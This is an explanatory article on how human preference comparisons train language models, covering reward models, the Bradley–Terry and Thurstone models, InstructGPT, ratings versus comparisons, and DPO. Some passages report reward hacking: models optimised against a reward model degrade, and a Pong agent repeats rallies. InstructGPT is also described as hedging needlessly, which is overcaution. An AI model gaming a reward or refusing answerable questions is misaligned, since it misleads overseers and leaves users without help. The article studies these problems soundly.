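# Human preference comparisons as a training signal for language models

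## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

In a human preference comparison, a person reads two or more of a language model's answers to the same request and records which one is better. Developers use these comparisons to train models in qualities for which nobody has managed to write a formula, such as clarity, helpfulness or tone. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick named OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as models that depended heavily on human-labelled data. Developers have since added comparisons made by AI models, in proportions they do not publish.

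Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old, in under 80 words, why the sky is blue. Answer A is correct and friendly but 140 words long. Answer B keeps to the limit but makes a small error by attributing the scattering of sunlight to tiny drops of water instead of air molecules.

Parts of this comparison can be checked objectively. A program can count the words, and a physics textbook explains what scatters the light. But there is no reference for how to weigh one small error against the surplus words, and the user didn't say. A teacher who has to fit the text on a worksheet might choose B and fix the mistake, while a parent reading aloud might never notice A's length. Whether a ten-year-old would follow either answer is entirely a matter of judgement.

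Someone who reads two answers can usually pick one without a general rule for weighing length against errors, because she only has to judge those two texts. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes a related intuition as central to the method: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Developers also train models to imitate good answers written by people, usually before training them on comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. A model trained only by imitation therefore gets no signal that "drops of water" is a worse error than "bounces" for "scatters".

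### From responses to a trained model

Researchers call the request a prompt, each answer a response, and the person who judges the responses an annotator. A preference comparison is the annotator's recorded choice between responses to the same prompt, whereas a rating is a score for a single response on a fixed scale, such as 5 out of 7.

Developers first sample several responses to the same prompt from a model that can already follow requests to some degree. The model picks its words partly at random, so the responses differ, and A and B could well come from the same model. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model family has its own writing style.

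Suppose the annotator then chooses B. The record now holds the prompt, the two answers and her choice, but not her reason. It would look the same whether she cared about the word limit, found A long-winded or missed the error altogether. Some interfaces let her note whether B is slightly or much better, though developers have often reduced this to a plain win or loss before training.

A language model in training writes far more responses than any team of annotators could read, so developers train a reward model to score responses in the annotators' place. They typically start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For the sky prompt, the reward model might output 0.4 for response A and 0.1 for response B. The annotator chose B, so training raises B's number relative to A's. A formula called the Bradley–Terry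 model converts the gap between the two numbers into an estimate of how likely people are to choose one response over the other. One comparison changes the reward model very little, but over tens of thousands it learns which features of text are associated with being chosen, and it can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model gives the whole response a single score. An algorithm (proximal policy optimisation in the early work) then adjusts the language model to make responses that scored better than expected more likely. No annotator takes part at this stage. If the reward model has learned from enough people who care about word limits, the language model's answers to requests with a limit should get shorter.

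Left alone, this procedure tends to find whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. A response that the original model would almost never have written incurs a large penalty, scaled by β. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the model from settling on one stock answer. Developers can then sample from the improved model, collect new comparisons and repeat the process.

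None of these steps establishes that the chosen response is good. As Lambert notes, it is only better than the alternatives shown, and they may all be wrong. If the annotator chooses B, a response with a physics error is recorded as the winner. A correct third response of 70 words would probably have beaten both, but the annotator couldn't choose it because the model didn't write it.

Only differences between the reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt affect its training, so adding 10 to every score would not change how well it predicts choices. The zero point is therefore a matter of convention. Stiennon and colleagues sensibly set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.

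### Origins of the method

Psychologists were turning choices into numbers long before language models existed. Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* measured how serious people thought various crimes were. Like the quality of a model's response, the seriousness of a crime has no answer key. Thurstone paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, and asked 266 University of Chicago students to underline the worse offence in each of the 171 pairs, guessing if they had to.

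Thurstone reasoned that if 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B must lie further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C do. With enough pairs, he could use the percentages to place every offence on a single line, with distances between them. He also checked the result against the data. He calculated from the positions on the line that 83 per cent of the students should rank seduction above forgery, and 82 per cent had done so.

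People compared things in pairs before Thurstone, but according to *The Measurement of Social Attitudes*, the practice lacked a quantitative logic. Thurstone supplied one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, which applies to handwriting specimens and children's drawings as well as to weights. He later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the scale's unit was "frankly subjective" but still allowed checks of internal consistency.

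Thurstone's theory describes a single observer who judges the same pair many times and gives varying answers. But he had one judgement per pair from each of 266 people, and he treated the differences between them as if one person's answers had varied. He acknowledged this weakness, but thought the approach safe for handwriting so long as the group "is not split in some curious way". A developer who pools many annotators' choices into one reward model makes much the same assumption, usually without saying so.

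Ninety years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied choices between pairs to modern reinforcement learning. The tasks involved movement and games rather than language. Simulated robots had to learn to move, and software agents to play Atari games, without access to the score. Instead, people watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, or that the two were equal or impossible to compare. An answer took three to five seconds on average.

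On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained the same way on the true score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between games don't deserve much weight.

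The backflip is a better argument for the method than any of the scores. Christiano and colleagues wanted a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a goal for which they saw no clear way to write a scoring rule, and which a person can hardly demonstrate with a body of that shape. Anyone can recognise a backflip, though. The robot learned it from 900 comparisons in under an hour of human time. (The judges here were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they were after.)

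The same experiments showed why researchers need to keep collecting comparisons as the model trains. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal in Pong. The agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019, with annotators choosing among four texts at a time. This went less smoothly than the backflip, because the annotators liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, which the researchers didn't want.

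Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, returned to summarisation in 2020 and supervised the annotators much more closely. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). These summaries could also be scored automatically with ROUGE, which measures a summary's overlap with one that a person wrote. On pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, annotators preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57 per cent of the time. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE predicted their preference no better than chance.

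The team collected 64,832 comparisons. Annotators then preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

Some of that advantage came from length. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and once the researchers controlled for this, their score against the human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained around a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. The reward model also favoured longer texts. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6 per cent of the time, against 76.4 per cent for people. A reward model with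 this bias might well prefer the 140-word answer about the sky. Gathering the comparisons also took thousands of hours, and the team could not put the same effort into collecting human-written summaries, so nobody knows how well imitation would have done with equal effort.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when training optimises too strongly for the reward model's scores. They weakened the penalty step by step and had annotators judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation they got worse, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

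*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to nearly every kind of request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate. For each of 33,207 training prompts, one contractor then ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model had several hundred thousand comparisons to learn from. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,144 prompts with no human labels.

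The resulting models were called InstructGPT. In the best-known result, annotators preferred the responses of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion parameters and no training on human feedback. This doesn't isolate the effect of the preference comparisons, because the small model had also learned from the demonstrations. In a fairer test, against a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned from demonstrations alone, annotators preferred InstructGPT 73.4 per cent of the time, so the comparisons did improve the responses, at least in the annotators' judgment. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

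The comparisons also introduced some oddities. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the contractors had tended to choose responses that hedged, because their instructions told them to reward humility about what one knows. They thought the reward model had then learned to favor such responses.

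"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" states whose preferences its model learned. The contractors who compared answers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI paid them to follow its guidelines, and the prompts came largely from its customers. To save money, most comparisons went to a single contractor, so the training data recorded one person's ordering of the answers without showing whether another person would have reversed it.

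## Why comparing can be easier than scoring, and when it is not

Instead of asking contractors to rank answers, a developer could ask them to rate each one separately. The usual argument for comparisons conflates the claim that people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one with the claim that they find it easier to compare two answers than to rate each.

If judging is easier than writing, developers have a reason to collect judgements as well as demonstrations. Lambert, who doesn't test whether judging is easier, reports that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep any ratings they collect as extra information. That practice needs a separate justification, because anyone who can recognise a good backflip could express that as a rating just as well as a choice.

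### The argument from personal scales

The argument for comparing is that people can put two answers in order without first deciding what a score of 5 means. It also holds that people use a rating scale differently, and that a comparison cancels this difference because the same person judges both answers.

Suppose two annotators both prefer answer B about the blue sky, which is short and has a small error, to answer A. The lenient annotator would give A a 5 and B a 6, and the strict one would give A a 2 and B a 3. If the lenient annotator rates only A and the strict one rates only B, A scores higher, 5 to 3, even though both annotators prefer B. If asked to compare the two answers, either annotator would choose B.

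In symbols, annotator i gives a response of quality q the rating

rating = aᵢ + bᵢ · q + noise

where aᵢ is her leniency and bᵢ is how much of the scale she uses. When she judges two responses, aᵢ drops out of the difference, and bᵢ can stretch the difference but not reverse it as long as it is positive.

The same cancellation happens, though, if one person rates both answers and the developer keeps only the order of her two ratings. So this is an argument against pooling different people's ratings, and it leaves open whether direct comparison is more accurate. Two ratings contain more information than their order, since the order can be derived from them but not the reverse. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this would rule out comparison being more accurate only if both kinds of judgement had the same kind of random error.

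*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested scoring against comparing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, some of whom supplied numbers while the others compared pairs. They turned each person's numbers into an order. For distances between cities, the order derived from numbers was wrong 46 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for direct comparisons. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare things by scoring each one in their heads.

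The gap was much smaller in the two tasks involving text. When people judged which of two paragraphs had more spelling mistakes, the error rates were 40 per cent for comparisons and 46 per cent for numbers. People also judged advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. Taglines have no correct order, so the researchers measured disagreement, which was 29 per cent for comparisons and 31 per cent for numbers. Of the seven tasks, this one is the closest to judging a model's responses, and the gap was only two percentage points.

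A comparison gives only one bit of information (which of the two is better), whereas a score from 0 to 100 can take many values. Shah and colleagues showed that comparisons give better estimates only when their random error is low enough to make up for the lost information. They advise collecting a few comparisons and a few scores on items with known answers and measuring the error in each. Tone and helpfulness have no known answers, so researchers usually measure how far people agree, which is a weaker test.

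### An experiment with 150 paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both scores and comparisons from the same people. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared the same paintings in pairs, with the option of a tie. Each genre had 50 paintings, and the experts judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on each quality.

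The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could consult reference paintings for each score level throughout. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 per cent across experts, and average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and correlated it with the panel's consensus. The correlations ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for pairs and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. These ranges overlap heavily, and the study's design gave comparisons an advantage. Each expert rated a painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 pairs, so an error in one comparison could average out. The experts spent roughly 108 hours on the pairs and 7 on the ratings. They also always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them.

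A fairer test looks at single judgements. For each of the 612 pairs, the researchers worked out which painting each expert's ratings favoured, then measured agreement on these derived choices. Kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, was 0.306 for the derived choices and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. All five experts agreed on 28.7 per cent of the derived choices and 42.4 per cent of the direct comparisons. Comparisons therefore still produced more agreement per judgement, although familiarity with the paintings may explain some of the difference.

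Per hour of work, ratings may well have done better. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings, which took less than an hour and a half in total, reached 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. (Three experts make up more than half of the panel, which flatters that figure.)

### From paintings to text

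In the painting study, comparisons improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. If comparing helps most where the criteria are vaguest, it should suit judging qualities like tone in a language model's answers. But an expert can look back and forth between two paintings in seconds, whereas an annotator who reaches the end of a second long answer may have forgotten details of the first.

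The closest parallel with text comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same machine translations by marking errors in one translation at a time, by marking errors in two side by side, and by simply choosing the better of two. Agreement was slightly higher for simple choice than for marking errors one translation at a time. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, it was 0.238 versus 0.218 for Chinese to English, and 0.240 versus 0.235 for English to German.

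These gains are tiny, but the researchers had deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement hard. Agreement was higher when translators marked errors side by side, at 0.251 and 0.359. In the German case, nearly all the benefit came from seeing both translations while looking for errors. Translators who saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time often marked a mistake in one version and missed it in another. They marked shared errors consistently 27 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when they saw both versions.

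Song and colleagues' results suggest that comparing also improves agreement about text, but by less than in the painting study. They compared choosing with marking errors, not with using a rating scale, so their results can't establish how far the painting study's findings apply to text.

### How often choices and ratings contradict each other

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons of language-model responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The gap in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference. But the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, and someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is very unlikely to prefer the one rated 2.

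Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found far more conflict between ratings and comparisons. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the same responses in pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59 per cent of 500 pairs. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats favoured opposite responses on 14.2 per cent of pairs, or about a third of those where both had a winner.

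Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people, because different annotators did the two tasks. (Zhao and colleagues cite the result as if the same annotators had done both.) Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others, with half a point if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and the comparisons match about 63 per cent of the time, so changing the format lowered agreement about as much as changing the annotator did. The format probably still has some effect, because the format test compared the combined judgements of two groups, which should be steadier than a single person's.

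Psychologists have found that the same people can reverse their preferences when they switch from choosing between options to pricing each one. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot with a large prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot. They attributed this to people paying more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price. Something similar may have happened in one case that Bansal and colleagues examined. Annotators who compared two responses preferred the dense one because the other seemed dull, while those who rated responses marked the dense one down, partly for not following the instructions.

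If the question shapes the preference in this way, a developer can't find out which format is right by collecting more of either. The choice of format also affects which training method appears to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's comparisons and another on its ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one.

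The format mattered much less in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They tested reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 per cent, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7, so the comparisons seem to have added something the ratings lacked.

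### What comparisons miss and what they cost

The winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer. Wang and colleagues' guidelines include a prompt that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. Annotators could mark such pairs "Neither response is valid", and the researchers left those judgements out. This avoids rewarding a wrong answer, but it also means the reward model doesn't learn that both answers were wrong.

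Ratings are better for discarding responses below a set quality. A reward model trained on them gives scores on the annotators' own scale, which ran from 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every response below 3. Wang and colleagues' best reward model, whose last stage of training used comparisons, gave scores between −33.5 and about 2.7, which have no such cut-off. To address this, Zhao and colleagues use both formats. They use comparisons to set the order, and they fix the scale with the ratings on which experts agreed.

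Annotators may also choose arbitrarily when two responses are about equally good. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted people to look harder for differences. This seems to have worked to some extent, since 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent winner. But they also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal, so some of that consistency may come from people applying the same rule. In 22 per cent of the pairs, disagreements left an average preference close to zero, and the researchers excluded these from training.

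A tie option spares annotators arbitrary choices but brings back the problem of personal scales, because each annotator has to decide how small a difference is too small to count. In the painting study, one expert never called a tie, while another called one in 25.7 per cent of comparisons. Even with a tie option, comparisons can distinguish between responses that receive equal ratings. Bansal and colleagues' annotators called ties on 30.9 per cent of pairs when comparing responses and gave equal ratings on 40.8 per cent when scoring them.

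Comparing two responses takes twice as much reading as rating one, but finding out which of two is better requires reading both, even if they are scored separately. The work grows steeply when there are many items and developers want every pair compared. Song and colleagues estimated that simply choosing between items cost about a third less than marking errors, but marking errors is unusually laborious.

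Length may matter more for accuracy than for cost. In both side-by-side formats, Song and colleagues' translators agreed most on the shortest passages. The researchers suspected that weighing accuracy against style in two texts at once gets harder for annotators as the texts get longer. Their passages averaged 32 words in one language pair and 72 in the other, and the responses in Bansal and colleagues' study averaged about 50. A model's answer to a technical question can run to several hundred words, and comparing may not work as well at that length.

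### What each format records

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Which one the annotator prefers | How strongly she prefers it, and whether either is good |
| Choice with a tie option | A preference, or that she sees no clear difference | Slight preferences that a forced choice might bring out |
| Strength scale | Which one she prefers and by how much | Whether either is good |
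| Best and worst of four | The order of five of the six possible pairs | The order of the two middle responses |
| Full ranking | The order of every pair | The size of the gaps between responses |
| Rating of one response | How good she thinks it is | Differences too small for the scale |

Lambert describes a five-point strength scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Like ratings, these scales depend on how each person uses them, since one annotator's "much better" may be another's "better". Wang and colleagues therefore defined the levels. "Slightly better" meant that the responses didn't differ in correctness or in how well they followed instructions, whereas a correct response was "much better" than an incorrect one. Before they removed outliers, agreement on direction and strength was still only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489.

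Recording how much better one response was than the other still helped. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on plain wins and losses, and another with three times as much weight on "much better" as on "slightly better". The first scored 91.5 per cent on RewardBench and the second scored 92.7 per cent.

With four responses, an annotator who picks the best and the worst makes two decisions and settles five pairs, because the best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the two in the middle. A full ranking, like those Ouyang and colleagues collected, also settles the sixth pair. But it requires a consistent order, so it hides cases where the annotator would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons. This seems to matter little. When Zhao and colleagues had experts compare paintings in pairs, each expert was inconsistent in this way on between 0.10 and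 4.47 per cent of sets of three paintings.

Many applications let users give a response a thumbs up or down, which is a rating with only two levels. As with any rating, users apply different standards, and some will approve of almost everything. However, this feedback suits normal use of a language model, where people see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with.

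## How choices are turned into scores

A reward model has to output a number for each response, but an annotator who picks B over A only indicates which is better. The Bradley–Terry model links the two by assuming that every response has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to calculate players' strength from tournament results. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same formula in different units.

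### From odds to scores

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 73 choose A. The odds in A's favour are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength p and assumes that the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = p(A) / p(B)

A choice then works like drawing one marble from a bag that holds p(A) marbles for A and p(B) for B. One of the two must win, so the probabilities add up to 1, which gives

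P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Strengths have to be positive, but a neural network can output any number. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the strength as the score, r = log p, which turns the ratio of strengths into a difference between scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ converts a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent.

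Suppose B also beats a third response, C, 73 per cent of the time. Each gap is about 1, so A is about 2 ahead of C, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 88 per cent of the time. In odds, that is 2.7 times 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1. This prediction doesn't require anyone to compare A with C, so a developer can score many responses from relatively few comparisons. But it is a strong assumption that gaps add up in this way. People might prefer A to B for its tone and B to C for its accuracy, and those two results don't guarantee that A will beat C 88 per cent of the time.

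The gap between two responses' scores measures how predictable the choice between them is, which can differ from how much better the chosen response is. If two responses are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone will pick the one without the typo, and the gap will be large. If 60 per cent of people love a poem and the rest hate it, its score will be only about 0.4 higher than that of a bland alternative.

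In Thurstone's 1927 theory, each time a single judge looks at a response, the judge forms an impression equal to the response's true value plus a normally distributed error, then picks the response with the stronger impression. The probability of choosing A over B is then Φ(s(A) − s(B)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the true value, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two errors. In the example, each gap is 0.61 in these units and the prediction for A against C is 89 per cent, one point above Bradley–Terry's. The two models differ more, in relative terms, on how often the weaker response wins when the gap is large. If two responses are separated by four gaps of 73 per cent each, the weaker one should win 1.8 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.7 per cent under Thurstone.

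### Fitting the reward model

With a handful of responses and many comparisons of each pair, a developer could estimate each response's score directly. In RLHF, most responses appear in only a few comparisons, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. The network therefore calculates r(x, y) from the text of the prompt x and the response y, and training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the quantity that training reduces is

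loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

In the earlier example, the reward model scored answer A about the blue sky at 0.4 and answer B at 0.1, and the annotator chose B. B's score minus A's is −0.3, so the reward model gave her choice a probability of 43 per cent, and the loss is 0.85. If she had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.55.

Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), the probability the reward model gave to the annotator making the opposite choice. In this example, that probability is 0.57. If B had been 3 points ahead, it would have been 0.05, so the scores change most when the reward model predicted the annotator's choice wrongly.

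Training with this loss moves the gap between two responses' scores toward the value that matches how often people choose each one. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose A over B, and the reward model predicts that A is chosen with probability s. Each of the 73 choices widens the gap in proportion to 1 − s, and each of the other 27 narrows it in proportion to s. These effects balance when 73(1 − s) = 27s, which gives s = 0.73.

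The loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so by itself it would push them apart without limit. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from one contractor each, so comparisons on other prompts have to limit the gap. All the scores depend on the same parameters, and if some annotators preferred the longer answer in similar cases while others preferred the shorter one, their choices pull the parameters in opposite directions. A predicted 73 per cent chance that people will prefer one answer then reflects how annotators chose between similar pairs, because nobody has measured how people would split on this pair.

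The zero point of the scores is a convention and can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 for an explanation of the sky and 1 for a cover letter doesn't show that the explanation is better of its kind. The scale does matter. If the gap between two responses to the same prompt doubles from 1 to 2, the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred rises from 73 to 88 per cent.

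### Rankings

When an annotator ranks K responses, the ranking contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Developers can apply the loss to each pair, but the pairs aren't independent evidence. If the annotator puts A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C. If she misreads one of nine responses, she may get all eight pairs that include it wrong.

Treating the pairs in a ranking as independent also gives the wrong probabilities. If people like three responses equally, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. But multiplying the 50 per cent probabilities of the three pairwise choices gives 1/8, because three independent choices have eight possible outcomes. Two of these are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and don't correspond to any ranking.

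The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared fitting whole rankings with splitting them into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and the score is a weighted sum of known features, both methods approach the true scores as the data grow. Fitting whole rankings uses more of the information in them, so it leaves less random error in large datasets. Zhu and colleagues also cite a recommendation that people rank no more than seven options,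 whereas some of InstructGPT's contractors had to rank nine.

### Ties and strength of preference

The basic loss needs a winner. To include ties, developers can replace the winner with a soft label q, the probability that people choose A:

loss = −q · log σ(gap) − (1 − q) · log σ(−gap), where gap = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The label q is 1 for a clear win for A and 0.5 for a tie. For a tie, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is 0. If seven out of ten annotators choose A, q is 0.7 and the best-fitting gap is 0.85. Soft labels such as 0.7 would let developers keep the near-even pairs that Wang and colleagues excluded from training.

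The choice of q is less obvious when one annotator calls A "slightly better". She has reported how strongly she prefers A but hasn't estimated how many other people would agree, and everyone might slightly prefer A. The developer therefore has to choose how to convert strength of preference into a probability.

Developers can also subtract a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m)

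With a margin m in the loss, the reward model must score the winner further ahead to reach the same loss. Touvron and colleagues at Meta made m larger when annotators called a response "significantly better" than when they called it "slightly better". In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) based m on expected agreement instead. They had a language model judge each pair ten times, then set m to 1 if all ten judgements matched, 0 if they split evenly, and values in between for other splits.

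To test this, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.572 to 0.626. It made almost no difference on the 44 pairs with a single correct answer. The gain is modest, and the test was small. The ten judgements also reflect random variation within one language model, which may differ a lot from disagreement between ten people.

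With margins, the gap between two responses' scores no longer corresponds to how often people choose each one, a side effect that soft labels avoid. Under Padmakumar and colleagues' formula, a 73–27 split in favour of A gives a margin of 0.46. If 73 per cent of annotators then choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.25 instead of 1, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula converts into 78 per cent. The order of the two responses is still right.

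### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself. It relies on a mathematical property of the reinforcement learning step. That step looks for a model π that earns high scores without moving too far from the original model π₀, with β setting the strength of the penalty. For any given scores, the best possible model has a known form:

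π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Responses with higher scores become more likely, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate, because it requires a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. DPO's loss is therefore the reward-model loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores:

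loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ] − β · log [ π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ] )

Training makes the winner more likely relative to the loser than it was under the original model. If β is 0.1, a gap of 1 between their scores requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow about 22,000-fold. The change for each word can be much smaller, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the winner has 100 words, making each about 10 per cent more likely would be enough.

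With DPO, the developer doesn't have to train a separate reward model or sample new responses during training. But the language model learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that DPO still assumes human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so switching to DPO doesn't help when that assumption fails.

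### When no set of scores fits

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

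Each two-to-one preference calls for a gap of 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps around any closed loop always add up to zero:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The reward model minimises its loss by giving all three responses the same score. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so at equal scores the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel, and unequal scores increase the loss. The reward model then predicts that each response in a pair has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, although two thirds of the annotators agree on every pair. It would give the same scores if the annotators had split evenly on every pair.

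*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes a way to divide comparison data into a part that fits a single ranking and a cyclic part. In the example, the ranking part is zero, so there is nothing for the scores to represent.

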